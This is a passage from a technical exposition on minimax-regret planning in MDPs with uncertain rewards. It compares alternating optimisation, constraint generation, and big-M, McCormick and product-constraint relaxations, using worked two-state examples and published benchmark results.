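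For 20 such MDPs with ten states and five actions, they plotted the gap between the subproblem's value and the master value over about eight seconds. As in the car problem, the gap shrank very quickly at first and slowly later, so a planner who can accept an approximate answer could stop after a fraction of the full running time and still have a guarantee. In their experience, the method needs relatively few constraints in total.

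With five actions, however, the total running time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier concluded that the exact method is feasible only for small MDPs. A modern solver would handle larger MDPs than their 2009 hardware and software could, but because the problem is NP-hard, we should still expect running time to grow this way. For a problem of allocating computing resources, with 90 states and 10 actions, they used a linear relaxation of the subproblem instead of solving it exactly.

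They attribute the computation time entirely to the subproblem, which needs a switch for every state-action pair. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 switches encoding $5^{10}$ deterministic policies, close to ten million. The solver has to search these policies again in every round, with a new $f$. Stopping early saves rounds but does not make any round faster, and even a single valid upper bound requires the solver to prove a limit on what the adversary can do.

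The tests also leave out coupled rewards. The algorithm handles any bounded polytope, and coupling can only shrink the set of reward functions available to the adversary. But the big-M constants do not shrink with it, so it is hard to predict from these results whether coupled problems would be easier or harder to solve.

A planner with a larger MDP has to replace the subproblem with one that is faster to solve. The lower bound remains valid if the replacement returns a reward function from the set together with its optimal value. The upper bound and the stopping test are no longer reliable, because the master value and the approximate regret may agree while the true maximum regret is higher. In a later paper, Regan and Boutilier kept the subproblem exact by replacing the mixed-integer program with many small linear programs, one for each policy that could be optimal. This works as long as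 there are not too many such policies.

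## Alternating between the adversary's policy and reward

The slow part of constraint generation is the subproblem, where the adversary chooses a reward function and a comparison policy together. Choosing either one alone is easy. In alternating optimisation, the planner simulates the adversary by fixing a reward function and finding the best comparison policy for it, then fixing that policy and finding the reward function under which it beats her own policy by the most. She repeats this until the regret stops rising. Her policy can incur the resulting regret, but its maximum regret may be higher.

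### The two steps

Let $f$ be the planner's policy and let $r_0$ be any reward function in the set. Round $k$ consists of two steps:

$$g_k \in \arg\max_{g \in F}\; r_{k-1}\cdot g, \qquad r_k \in \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; r\cdot(g_k - f).$$

The policy step is an ordinary MDP with known rewards. The planner's policy does not affect its solution, because $r_{k-1}\cdot f$ is constant once the rewards are fixed. The reward step is a linear program over the reward set. It pushes rewards up where $g_k$ acts more often than $f$ and down where $g_k$ acts less often. If the reward set is a box, no solver is needed, because each reward goes to the top or bottom of its interval. If the rewards are coupled, raising one may limit how far another can fall, and the linear program finds the best trade-off.

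The regret cannot fall from one step to the next:

$$r_{k-1}\cdot(g_k - f) \;\le\; r_k\cdot(g_k - f) \;\le\; r_k\cdot(g_{k+1} - f).$$

The left inequality holds because $r_{k-1}$ was still available when the reward step chose $r_k$. The right one holds because $g_k$ was still available when the next policy step chose $g_{k+1}$.

The process also has to end. The middle quantity in the chain is what Regan and Boutilier call the pairwise maximum regret of $f$ against $g_k$, the most by which $g_k$ can beat $f$ under any reward function in the set. It depends only on the two policies, so if it rises strictly from round to round, no comparison policy can appear twice. If the solver always returns deterministic policies, of which there are $|A|^{|S|}$, the improving rounds must therefore run out. This argument gives no smaller bound on the number of improving rounds.

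Every quantity in the chain is at most the regret of $f$ under some reward function in the set, so each is a lower bound on $\mathrm{MR}(f)$. The argument does not show that the last one equals $\mathrm{MR}(f)$.

Plotting each policy's value against the rewards shows why. Let $V(r) = \max_g r\cdot g$ be the best achievable value under $r$. Each policy's value is a straight line (or a flat plane, when there are several rewards) as a function of $r$. $V$ is the upper edge of all these lines, so it is piecewise linear and convex, as Regan and Boutilier note. The regret of $f$ at $r$ is the height of $V$ above the line for $f$. The reward step uses only the line for $g_k$, and moves to wherever that line is highest above the line for $f$. Since $V$ is never below the line for $g_k$, the regret at the new point is at least as large as the gap between the two lines. But the line for $g_k$ gives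 no information about policies that are mediocre at the current rewards and excellent somewhere else.

### The coin toss again

In the two-state example, the policy "go, then toss a fair coin" has value $(x+y)/2$. Its maximum regret is 0.5 on the box and 0.4 on both the band and the equal set.

Suppose the planner starts the alternation on the box at $x = y = 0$. The best policy at that point is "safe", which is worth 0.4. The regret against "safe" is $0.4 - (x+y)/2$, which is largest when both rewards are 0, so the rewards don't change. The search stops at 0.4, below the true value of 0.5.

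If the adversary starts at $x = y = 0.5$, going left, going right and tossing the coin are each worth 0.5, so the initial regret is 0. Suppose the MDP solver returns "go, then left". The coin toss's regret against that policy is $(x-y)/2$, and the reward step raises it to 0.5 by choosing $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. Going left is still the best policy for these rewards, so the search ends at the true maximum.

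That success depended on how the solver broke a tie. Every mixture of left and right is optimal at $x = y = 0.5$. If the solver had returned the even mixture, the adversary's policy would have been the same as the coin toss, so the regret would have been 0 for every reward function and the search would have stopped immediately. Simplex solvers and policy iteration avoid this because they return deterministic policies. Interior-point solvers tend to return mixtures when there is a tie, unless they finish by moving to a corner.

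On the equal set, the search can fail if it starts at $x = y = 1$. Going left is optimal there, but left and right always give the same reward, so the regret against going left is 0 for every reward function in the set. A solver that leaves the rewards unchanged will return 0, although the true maximum regret is 0.4. If the solver instead breaks the tie by moving to $x = y = 0$, the next policy step finds "safe" and the search reaches 0.4.

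The table gives the result for the coin toss from three starting points, assuming that the solver returns a deterministic policy and that the rewards stay the same when changing them would gain nothing.

| Starting rewards | Box | Band | Equal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = y = 0$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $x = y = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $x = y = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| True maximum regret | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

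The starting points that work on the box are the ones that fail on the band. Coupling limits how much left's reward can exceed right's, which lowers the peaks where the adversary compares the coin toss with a turn. It doesn't affect the peak at $x = y = 0$, where the adversary compares the coin toss with "safe".

### Mountain climbing in bilinear programming

The adversary's problem is a bilinear program. Its objective is linear in each of two blocks of variables when the other is fixed, and each block has its own linear constraints. Operations researchers have studied such problems since the 1970s, when Hiroshi Konno called the alternating method "mountain climbing" and used it as one stage of an exact algorithm. After each climb, his algorithm makes a cut that removes a region containing nothing better than the best point found so far, then climbs again in what remains. Such cuts can make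 a local method find a global optimum, but the worst-case running time is still a problem, as expected for an NP-hard task.

The alternation stops when the adversary can't increase the regret by changing only her policy or only the rewards. If each is also the only best reply to the other, the stopping point is a local maximum. A small change to either one alone lowers the regret by an amount proportional to the size of the change. Changing both adds a term proportional to the product of the two changes, which is too small to make up the loss. With ties, the stopping point may not even be a local maximum. On the box, for example, the coin toss compared with itself at $x = y = 0.5$ has a regret of 0. The adversary can get a positive regret by shifting her policy slightly towards left while raising $x$ and lowering $y$, but she has to change the policy and the rewards together, which the alternation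 never does.

Alternating optimisation can get stuck at a policy and reward that the adversary cannot improve by changing either one alone, even though changing both together would increase regret. Planning for teams has the same difficulty. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* connects the adversary's problem to a class of team problems in which several agents each have a nearly independent MDP and only a joint reward ties them together. If every agent but one keeps a fixed policy, the remaining agent can plan alone, so a team could also alternate and get stuck. The paper refers to a successive-approximation method for these team problems that gives an error bound whenever it is stopped, and suggests that the method could be adapted to uncertain rewards. The method builds up a collection of policies, each of which is a best reply to something the other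 agent might do. Alternating optimisation keeps only the current policy and has no such bound.

In machine learning, *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) lists alternating minimisation among the direct methods that practitioners prefer. It reports that these methods often outperform convex relaxation, though theorists often understand them poorly. Theorems that guarantee a global optimum typically require extra structure and a starting point close to that optimum. To start close enough, the adversary would already need to know roughly which reward function hurts the planner most.

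### Choosing where to start

Each run takes little computation, so the obvious remedy is to run the alternation from many starting points and keep the highest regret. The result is still a valid lower bound, and adding more starting points cannot loosen it.

The number of starts needed depends on the reward set. Suppose the planner draws the starting rewards for the coin toss uniformly at random. On the box, the search misses the true maximum only if $x$ and $y$ are both below 0.4, so a single start succeeds 84% of the time. On the band, the search succeeds only if $x$ and $y$ are both below 0.4. That region makes up about 21% of the band's area, so the planner would need 13 independent starts for a 95% chance of success.

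In a real problem she doesn't know these percentages, and agreement between runs is weak evidence that they have found the maximum regret. On the band, four random starts all return 0.25 about 38% of the time. She might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the coin toss has a maximum regret of 0.25.

She can do better than drawing the starting rewards at random. Rewards that make her own policy optimal are poor starts, because the policy step may return that same policy, which leaves a regret of 0 everywhere. This happens for "safe" on the box when the search starts at $x = y = 0$ and ends at a regret of 0, although the true maximum is 0.6. It also helps if the starts favour different comparison policies, since two starts with the same best policy lead to the same reward step and usually to the same answer. For the coin toss, one start where "safe" is best and one where a turn is best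 are enough on all three sets.

Sometimes theory shows where the local maxima are. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) studies one-shot decisions when the probability distribution of an unknown quantity may differ from a reference distribution by a limited amount. The adversary picks a distribution and a comparison decision, and the regret is generally not concave in that decision. But for a newsvendor who must order papers before knowing demand, Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that the worst-case regret is concave in the comparison order on each side of the actual order. Two one-dimensional searches, one among smaller orders and one among larger ones, therefore give the exact maximum.

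In their example, a one-sided search can understate the maximum regret. Newspapers cost 0.1 and sell for 2, and demand is roughly 100. Ordering 125.48 papers gives the smallest maximum regret, 3.07. At that order, the regrets from ordering too much and too little have equally high peaks, so a search on either side would find the maximum. Ordering 111.54 papers gives the best worst-case profit, but its maximum regret is 8.79, which comes from ordering too little. A search among only smaller orders would find at most 3.07 there, because the regret from ordering too much falls as the order shrinks. For a broader class of losses, Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that evaluating the regret of one fixed decision is NP-hard, so a shortcut like checking two peaks is not generally available.

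The two-state example also has policies with equal peaks, like the newsvendor's two. For the optimal policy on the band, all three peaks are 0.32, so the alternation reaches the true maximum regret from every starting point. The same happens with the optimal policy on the equal set, where both peaks are 0.24. It doesn't happen on the box, where the coin toss is optimal but still has a peak at 0.4, below its maximum regret. Minimising maximum regret can therefore make the alternation more reliable by lowering the highest peaks until they equal others, but it doesn't always make all the peaks equal.

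### Using it inside constraint generation

When the alternation is used to solve the subproblem of constraint generation, it needs a starting reward function in every round. Starting from the replies already on the list can end the run too early on the band, even though those replies gave earlier policies high regret.

After two replies, the list contains $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$ with "go, then left", and $x = 0.5$, $y = 1$ with "go, then right". The master problem returns the coin toss and a value of 0.25. If the alternation starts from either listed reward function, it stays there and also gives 0.25. Because the two values agree, the algorithm stops and returns the coin toss as optimal, with a minimax regret of 0.25. The coin toss actually has a maximum regret of 0.4, and the minimax regret is 0.32. Also starting the alternation from $x = y = 0$ would have revealed the error and added the missing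 constraint.

The planner can use the alternation and still get an exact answer. Whenever the alternation finds a regret above the master value, she has a valid new constraint and can skip the mixed-integer program for that round. When it finds none, she runs the mixed-integer program to check whether one exists. The solver can then use the alternation's best regret to discard any branch whose upper bound is no higher. She always has to run the mixed-integer program at least once, because the alternation can't prove that no regret above the master value exists.

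If even one exact run is out of reach, she has a lower bound on minimax regret but no upper bound.

### Alternating between planner and adversary

Alternating between the planner and the adversary is a different procedure, and it can go on forever. The planner picks the best policy for the latest reward function, then the adversary picks the reward function and comparison policy that maximise her regret, and they repeat.

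On the box, suppose the planner goes left. The adversary replies with $x = 0$, $y = 1$, for a regret of 1. The planner then goes right, which is the best policy for those rewards. The adversary replies with $x = 1$, $y = 0$, again for a regret of 1, and the planner goes left again. Both policies in the cycle have a maximum regret of 1. The coin toss has a maximum regret of only 0.5, but the cycle never reaches it.

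When the adversary alternates between optimizing her policy and her reward function, both steps raise the regret, and the earlier proof relies on this. The proof fails when she alternates with the planner, because the planner's steps lower the regret and no other quantity rises throughout.

Constraint generation avoids the cycle by keeping a list of the adversary's old choices. Once both reward functions are on the list, the planner's best policy is the coin toss. Averaging the policies in the cycle would also give the coin toss, but this is partly luck, because on the band the same cycle between left and right has the same average and the coin toss isn't optimal.

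Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is a more careful form of averaging that does work. Each side plays its best reply to the average of the other side's past play. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge to optimal play in finite zero-sum games. The regret game reduces to a finite game because it is enough to consider the corners of the reward set and the deterministic policies. But the adversary's replies must be exact, so the planner still has to solve the hard subproblem in every round, and convergence can be slow.

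### What Regan and Boutilier found

Regan and Boutilier considered alternating optimisation in 2009 as a way to replace the adversary's quadratic program with a sequence of linear programs. They gave no figures for it, but reported that a linear relaxation of the mixed-integer subproblem did as well in practice.

Regan's later research-proposal slides list the two approximations as alternatives to solving the subproblem exactly within constraint generation. According to the slides, both had low error in tests, but "we have no bound on this error". The slides also describe the exact mixed-integer method as effective for MDPs with fewer than ten states, so a planner would need an approximation even for fairly small problems. In 2010, Regan and Boutilier compared the computation time of the mixed-integer method with that of three methods based on nondominated policies, but did not include the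 alternation.

The "low error" is encouraging but hard to extend to other problems. It can be measured only where the exact answer is available, which favours small MDPs, and the random test problems in 2009 gave every reward its own interval. In the two-state example, a random start does well on that kind of reward set but badly on the band. A planner with coupled rewards therefore has more reason to use several starts, including the reward function that the linear relaxation produces. Since the regret never falls during the alternation, the final lower bound will be at least as good as the starting one.

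## Linear relaxations of the maximum-regret problem

Alternating optimisation gives only lower bounds on a policy's maximum regret, but a linear relaxation gives an upper bound. It replaces the adversary's problem with a linear program that includes every allowed pair of reward function and comparison policy, each with its true regret, plus some combinations that the adversary could not actually choose. Adding choices cannot lower a maximum, so the program's optimum is at least the policy's maximum regret. The bound is close if the extra combinations raise the optimum only slightly.

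A relaxation also lets the planner skip constraint generation. Write everything the relaxed adversary chooses, rewards included, as one vector $z$ with constraints $Gz \le h$. Her objective is $(c - \hat f)\cdot z$, where $\hat f$ holds the planner's occupancy frequencies in the reward positions and zeros elsewhere. Linear programming duality turns her maximum into a minimum:

$$\max_{Gz \le h} \; (c-\hat f)\cdot z \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \{\, h\cdot\lambda \;:\; G^{\top}\lambda = c - \hat f \,\}.$$

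The planner's frequencies $f$ appear linearly on the right, so she can minimise over $\lambda$ and $f$ together in a single linear program. Solving it gives her a policy and a certified upper bound on minimax regret.

### Fractional switches

In the mixed-integer subproblem, a binary switch $I(s,a)$ marks the action that the comparison policy takes in each state. Regan and Boutilier let the switches take fractional values, requiring only that they be non-negative and add up to 1 in each state, and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

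Fractional switches let the adversary inflate the values. The constraint $V(s) \le Q(s,a) + (1 - I(s,a))M(s,a)$ was meant to hold $V$ down to the value of the chosen action. If two actions each have a switch of one half, $V$ can exceed both of their values by half a big-M constant. We can work out how far $V$ can rise by solving each constraint for $I(s,a)$ and adding up over the actions:

$$\sum_a \frac{V(s) - Q(s,a)}{M(s,a)} \;\le\; |A| - 1.$$

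If all the constants in a state equal $M$, $V(s)$ can exceed the average action value by up to $M(|A|-1)/|A|$. With five actions, that is $0.8M$.

In the two-state example, suppose the planner goes and then tosses a fair coin, and the reward set is the box. The relaxed program has an optimal solution with $x = y = 0$. In state 2, both switches are one half, which raises $V$ to 0.5 although both turns give zero reward. In state 1, where the constants are 0.6 for "safe" and 1 for "go", the switch for "go" is 0.6875, which raises $V$ to 0.8125. The coin toss yields 0 under these rewards, so the optimum of the relaxed program is 0.8125, while the policy's maximum regret is 0.5.

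The planner can also ignore $V$ and keep only the reward function. This function satisfies the original constraints, so solving an ordinary MDP for it gives a true regret, which is a lower bound on the maximum. Here the best policy at $x = y = 0$ is "safe", and the regret is 0.4. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0.4 and an upper bound of 0.8125 on the true value of 0.5. Regan and Boutilier use the lower bound. They note that the relaxed $V$ may include a fraction of the big-M term, so it does not reflect what any policy would earn.

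Either number can be accurate when the other is poor. If the planner plays "safe", the relaxed optimum is 0.6 on all three reward sets, which equals the true maximum regret. But several reward functions reach that optimum in the relaxation, and on the equal set a solver may return $x = y = 0.5$, where the regret of "safe" is only 0.1.

Coupling does not tighten the upper bound for the coin toss. The point $x = y = 0$ belongs to all three sets and the constants are the same for each, so the relaxed optimum is 0.8125 on the band and the equal set too, where the true maximum regret is 0.4. If the planner chooses her policy to minimise the relaxed optimum, she plays safe with probability 0.625 and splits the rest evenly between the turns. This gives an upper bound of 0.5625 on the minimax regret for every set, while the true values are 0.5, 0.32 and 0.24.

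### How large the constants get

The quality of the upper bound depends on the big-M constants, $M(s,a) = V^{\top}(s) - Q^{\bot}(s,a)$. Let $Q^{\top}$ be the action values when every reward is as high as it can be. Then

$$M(s,a) = \bigl[V^{\top}(s) - Q^{\top}(s,a)\bigr] + \bigl[Q^{\top}(s,a) - Q^{\bot}(s,a)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is how much worse action $a$ is than the best action under the highest rewards. The second comes from uncertainty about the rewards. If the widest reward interval has width $\Delta$, lowering every reward to its minimum reduces any fixed policy's return by at most $\Delta$ per step, so the second bracket is at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. It equals that amount when all intervals have the same width. Intervals of width 0.1 therefore add 2 to every constant at a discount factor of 0.95, and 10 at 0.99. If the planner knows every reward exactly, the constant for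 the best action is 0 and the relaxation is exact.

The discount factor enters a second time because inflating $V$ in one state also raises the action values of the states before it. Consider a single state that recurs forever, with two actions whose rewards both lie in $[0,1]$ and a discount factor of 0.95. Both constants are 20, so with the switches at one half, $V$ can exceed the average action value by 10 at every step, which adds up to 200 after discounting. A planner who tosses a fair coin at each step has a maximum regret of only 10 (the adversary sets one action's reward to 1 and the other's to 0), but the relaxed optimum is 200. The constants grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

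The planner can easily fix part of this by adding the constraint $V(s) \le V^{\top}(s)$, which holds for every feasible reward function. The constraint is redundant in the integer program, but it tightens the relaxation, lowering its value from 200 to 20. That is still twice the true value, and the constraint doesn't change the 0.8125 in the two-state example.

### The 2009 tests, and a run that stops too early

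Regan and Boutilier tested the relaxation on randomly generated MDPs with different numbers of states. The relative error in maximum regret, averaged over 100 runs, was small and did not grow with the number of states. When they used the relaxation to generate constraints, the relative error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average. The relaxation was also far faster than the mixed-integer program. On their resource-allocation problem, each minimax computation took under three seconds.

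These figures are good evidence that the relaxation tends to find damaging reward functions. But they concern the lower bound, so a planner cannot add 10% to the result and treat the sum as a guarantee. The test problems were also small, with no coupled rewards.

As with the alternation, the master value remains a valid lower bound on minimax regret, but Regan and Boutilier warn that constraint generation may no longer converge to the right answer. The band shows how this can happen. Each row below gives the reward function that the relaxation selects for the current policy, the policy's true regret under that reward function, and the relaxed optimum.

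| Policy | Master value | Reward selected | True regret there | Relaxed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | none yet | $x=1$, $y=0.5$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Go, then left | 0 | $x=0$, $y=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.906 |
| Go, then toss a fair coin | 0.25 | $x=y=0$ | 0.4 | 0.813 |
| Safe 0.3, left 0.5, right 0.2 | 0.28 | $x=y=0$ | 0.28 | 0.693 |

In the last round, the true regret at the selected reward equals the master value, so the usual stopping test would end the run and report a minimax regret of 0.28. The correct value is 0.32, and the final policy has a regret of 0.43 at $x = 0.5$, $y = 1$. The planner could have noticed the problem from the last column, where the smallest relaxed optimum is 0.6, for "safe". The run therefore proves only that minimax regret lies between 0.28 and 0.6.

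Starting the alternation from the relaxation's reward function would not have helped here, because the alternation stays at $x = y = 0$. A planner who combines the two methods still needs other starting points.

### Bounding each product separately

The second relaxation goes back to the formulation with occupancy frequencies, in which the adversary's gain contains a product $r(s,a)\,g(s,a)$ for every state and action. It replaces each product with a new variable $z(s,a)$ and bounds that variable using the ranges of the two factors. Suppose $r(s,a)$ lies between $r^{\downarrow}$ and $r^{\uparrow}$, and $g(s,a)$ lies between 0 and $\bar g$. Then $(r^{\uparrow} - r)\,g$ and $(r - r^{\downarrow})(\bar g - g)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying these out and writing $z$ for $rg$ gives

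$$z \le r^{\uparrow} g \qquad\text{and}\qquad z \le \bar g\, r - r^{\downarrow}(\bar g - g).$$

Two similar inequalities bound $z$ from below, but they don't matter here because the adversary wants $z$ to be large. The four inequalities together are called the McCormick envelope, after Garth McCormick, who published them in 1976. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, note that for a single product the four inequalities describe the convex hull exactly, so no linear inequalities in $r$, $g$ and $z$ could be tighter. The resulting program has one extra variable and two extra constraints per state-action pair, and needs no switches or big-M constants.

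When the reward set is a box, we can calculate the exact error that the McCormick relaxation introduces for each state-action pair. For a fixed $g(s,a)$, the most that the pair can contribute to regret is the larger of $r^{\uparrow}(g-f)$ and $r^{\downarrow}(g-f)$. As a function of $g$, this maximum is piecewise linear with a kink at $g = f$. The McCormick relaxation replaces it with the straight line between its values at $g = 0$ and $g = \bar g$. This line is exact at the endpoints and too high in between, by at most $\bar g\,(r^{\uparrow} - r^{\downarrow})/4$.

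For selection problems on a box, the relaxation is exact. The relaxed regret is linear in $g$, so a deterministic policy maximises it, and the line is correct at 0 and 1, the only frequencies such a policy has. This gives the linear program that Mastin and colleagues derived. The relaxation is also exact for the recurring state with two actions, because a deterministic policy takes each action either always or never. The McCormick bound on the coin toss's regret there is exactly 10, whereas fractional switches gave 200.

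In most MDPs, some frequencies lie strictly between the two ends of their range, so the bound can be too high. The total error on a box is at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, because the error for each state-action pair is at most $\Delta g(s,a)$ and the frequencies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The McCormick bound can be loose when rewards are coupled. For the coin toss in the two-state example, the bound is 0.5 on the box, the band and the equal set, but the true maximum regret is 0.5 only on the box and 0.4 on the other two. The relaxed adversary can choose $x = y = 0.5$ and a comparison policy that goes left half the time and right half the time. Both inequalities for left then become $z \le 0.5$, and the same holds for right, so she can set both variables to 0.5, for a total reward of 1. No policy can actually get more than 0.5 when both turns have reward 0.5. To get 1, she would need $x = 1$ whenever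 she goes left and $y = 1$ whenever she goes right, while both rewards average 0.5.

A planner who plays safe with probability $p_{\text{safe}}$ earns $0.5 - 0.1\,p_{\text{safe}}$ at $x = y = 0.5$, so her relaxed regret is at least 0.5 under any policy. Since that reward function belongs to all three sets, the best minimax regret that the McCormick relaxation can certify is 0.5 on each of them, which is exact only for the box. On the equal set, the program contains the constraint $x = y$, but it bounds left's product using only the range of $x$ and right's product using only the range of $y$. Once $z$ replaces each product, no constraint requires the two products to come from the same reward function.

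### Tighter ranges

The error of an envelope is proportional to the ranges of its two factors, so narrowing the ranges reduces the error. Suppose a reward is between 0 and 1, and the planner and the comparison policy each collect it half the time. The true regret from that reward is 0. With the range $[0,1]$ for the comparison frequency, the envelope allows a regret of 0.25. If no policy can collect the reward less than half the time, the range is $[0.5, 1]$, and the envelope gives 0.

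The planner can find each variable's true range by solving two linear programs, one to minimise the variable and one to maximise it. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) also repeats this over the relaxed program itself, a standard technique called optimisation-based bound tightening. Narrower ranges give tighter envelopes, which may narrow the ranges again.

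They use it for MDPs whose transition probabilities are polynomials in a few unknown parameters, such as the reliability of a communication channel that affects many transitions at once. Their tests use a policy's value under the worst and best parameters as the objective, not its regret. On six families of benchmarks, each with 100,000 simulated trajectories, using the shared parameters gave much tighter bounds than treating every transition separately.

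Those tests also show that even exact parameter ranges can give loose bounds if the dependencies between parameters are ignored. On the smallest instance of a benchmark called Engagement, bounds that accounted for these dependencies placed a policy's expected reward between 39.8 and 45. When Schnitzer and colleagues computed the exact range of each parameter and then let the parameters vary independently, the bounds were 16.6 and 5,422.

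The two-state example has the same problem. On the equal set, $x$ and $y$ each range over all of $[0,1]$, so bound tightening cannot remove anything and the certified minimax regret stays at 0.5.

Splitting a range can help when tightening cannot. The planner divides the interval for $x$ at 0.5, builds an envelope for each half and takes the larger of the two relaxed optima. On the equal set, this split makes the bound on the coin toss exact, at 0.4, and lowers the best certified minimax regret from 0.5 to 0.32. The true value is 0.24, and more splits would bring the bound closer to it. But splitting each of $n$ independent rewards once produces $2^n$ pieces, and using binary variables to choose among them makes the problem a mixed-integer program again.

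Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, use a piecewise McCormick relaxation of this kind. They aim to learn how a decision maker values gains and losses, and how she distorts probabilities, from her comparisons of lotteries. They tested the procedure on synthetic queries and measured how well the elicited preferences matched the true ones, so their results provide little evidence of how tight the relaxation would be for regret in an MDP.

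The best published results for plain McCormick envelopes come from a setting with very narrow ranges. Schnitzer and colleagues (2025) study MDPs whose states have several independent components, so each transition probability is a product of uncertain factors. They compute the worst-case value of the best policy on seven benchmarks. The envelopes matched the exact answer to the precision reported, while multiplying the interval endpoints gave errors of 8% to 36%. On an aircraft collision-avoidance model, the exact method took 2,536 seconds and the envelopes took 44.

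In those benchmarks, each factor could differ from its nominal value by at most 0.025, so its range was at most 0.05 wide. The envelope of a product of two factors was therefore off by at most $0.05 \times 0.05 / 4$, or about 0.0006. For a reward range of 1 and an occupancy range of 20, which a discount factor of 0.95 permits, the same formula gives a maximum error of 5. The zero errors in the benchmarks are therefore no reason to expect equally tight bounds on regret.

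### Multiplying the reward constraints by policy variables

The third relaxation preserves the coupling between rewards by multiplying every constraint on the rewards, including those that involve several rewards, by every policy variable. The McCormick inequalities, by contrast, come from multiplying the range of one reward by the range of one frequency.

In the two-state example, the comparison policy mixes three options: safe, left and right. Let $q_k$ be the weight on option $k$. Multiplying $Cr \le d$ by $q_k$ gives $C(q_k r) \le d\,q_k$. This is linear once a new vector $u_k$ replaces the product $q_k r$. Since the weights add up to 1, the vectors must satisfy $\sum_k u_k = r$.

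Wherever $q_k$ is positive, we can define $r_k = u_k/q_k$, and the multiplied constraints say that $r_k$ belongs to the reward set. The relaxed adversary may therefore use a different reward function for each option, as long as their weighted average is $r$. If $g_k$ is the policy that always takes option $k$, her regret is

$$\sum_k q_k \; r_k\cdot(g_k - f).$$

Every term is a weight times a regret that an adversary could actually produce by choosing reward function $r_k$ and comparison policy $g_k$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest value, so the relaxation is exact on all three sets, meaning that its optimum equals the policy's maximum regret.

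| Upper bound on minimax regret | Box | Band | Equal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional switches | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| McCormick envelopes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product constraints | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Exact value | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The product constraints exclude the troublesome point on the equal set. If the comparison policy goes left half the time and collects 0.5 from doing so, the reward function for left must have $x = 1$. The constraint $x = y$ also applies to that reward function, so it has $y = 1$. The reward function for right must also have $x = y = 1$, so the average of the two cannot be $x = y = 0.5$.

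The argument works because the policies form a simplex, a shape like a triangle or a tetrahedron in which every point is a mixture of the corners in only one way. The policy variables are then the weights on the deterministic policies. When a problem has several decisions, the set of policies is usually not a simplex. For example, two successive choices between two actions give four deterministic policies, whose mixtures form a square. The centre of the square is the midpoint of both diagonals, so it is a mixture of the corners in more than one way.

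For such an MDP, the planner multiplies the reward constraints by each $g(s,a)$ and the flow equations by each reward. The resulting relaxation is at least as tight as the McCormick relaxation, because it implies the McCormick inequalities, but it need not be exact. Suppose the first choice gives a reward of $u$ for "up" and $-u$ for "down", the second gives $v$ for "up" and $-v$ for "down", and the planner knows only that $|u| + |v| \le 1$. If she tosses a fair coin for each choice, her expected reward is 0. The best policy gets $|u| + |v|$, so her maximum regret is 1.

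The relaxed adversary can get 2. For the first choice, she pairs "up" with the reward function $u=1$, $v=0$ and "down" with $u=-1$, $v=0$, giving each a weight of one half. For the second choice, she pairs "up" with $u=0$, $v=1$ and "down" with $u=0$, $v=-1$. She earns 1 from each choice. Both pairs average to $u = v = 0$, and the product constraints restrict only these averages. The planner would get the same bound by replacing the coupled set with the box $|u| \le 1$, $|v| \le 1$.

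She could make the relaxation exact again by giving each of the four deterministic policies its own weight, but a larger MDP has too many policies for this. Even without these weights, the product relaxation is large. With 90 states and 10 actions, there are 900 rewards and 900 frequencies, so it has 810,000 product variables, compared with 900 in the McCormick relaxation.

### A related relaxation for uncertain distributions

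Fiechtner and Blanchet use the same construction for one-shot decisions, where $\delta$ is the greatest distance allowed between the true distribution and the data. Their loss function is the largest of several linear functions. For each data point, the adversary chooses weights on those functions, and her problem contains the product of each weight and her comparison decision. Fiechtner and Blanchet replace each product with a new variable. For each data point, the new variables must add up to the comparison decision, and each one divided by its weight must be an allowed decision.

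Each data point has its own simplex of weights, and all the data points share one comparison decision, much as two choices share one reward function. The relaxation is not exact in general, but Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that it is exact when $\delta$ is 0 and when $\delta$ is at least the greatest distance between two possible outcomes. For values of $\delta$ in between, if outcomes and decisions are bounded, the relaxation's value exceeds the true maximum regret by at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss in the uncertain quantity.

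That guarantee can be weak. In the newsvendor example, where $L = 2$ and $\delta = 10$, it allows an error of 40, more than ten times the smallest achievable maximum regret. The relaxation performed much better than this in experiments. With 1,000 demand samples and a wholesale price of 0.1, its order quantity nearly matched the exact one for $\delta$ up to about 6, and the difference in regret was even smaller. With a wholesale price of 1.5, the two order quantities were indistinguishable over the whole range of $\delta$. For two products with linked demand and 100 samples, the relaxed policy's regret was almost the same as the optimum.

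Fiechtner and Blanchet also compared their method with an earlier relaxation by Cho and Yang, which is NP-hard to compute. On a newsvendor problem with 300 samples, Cho and Yang's upper bounds were slightly tighter, but computing them could take well over 90 seconds, while the new relaxation took about 0.1 seconds.

The last test, on investment portfolios, needs a modified method because the loss contains products of decisions and uncertain returns. It divides the comparison decisions into small regions around chosen centres and drops a product term within each region. This can push the result below the true maximum regret by an amount proportional to $\delta$ and to the size of the regions, so an investor who wants a certified upper bound has to add that amount back. With ten risky assets and 300 samples, the exact policy required too much computation, so the test shows how the relaxed portfolio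 behaves but not how close it is to the best one.

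## Enumerating the policies that some reward makes optimal

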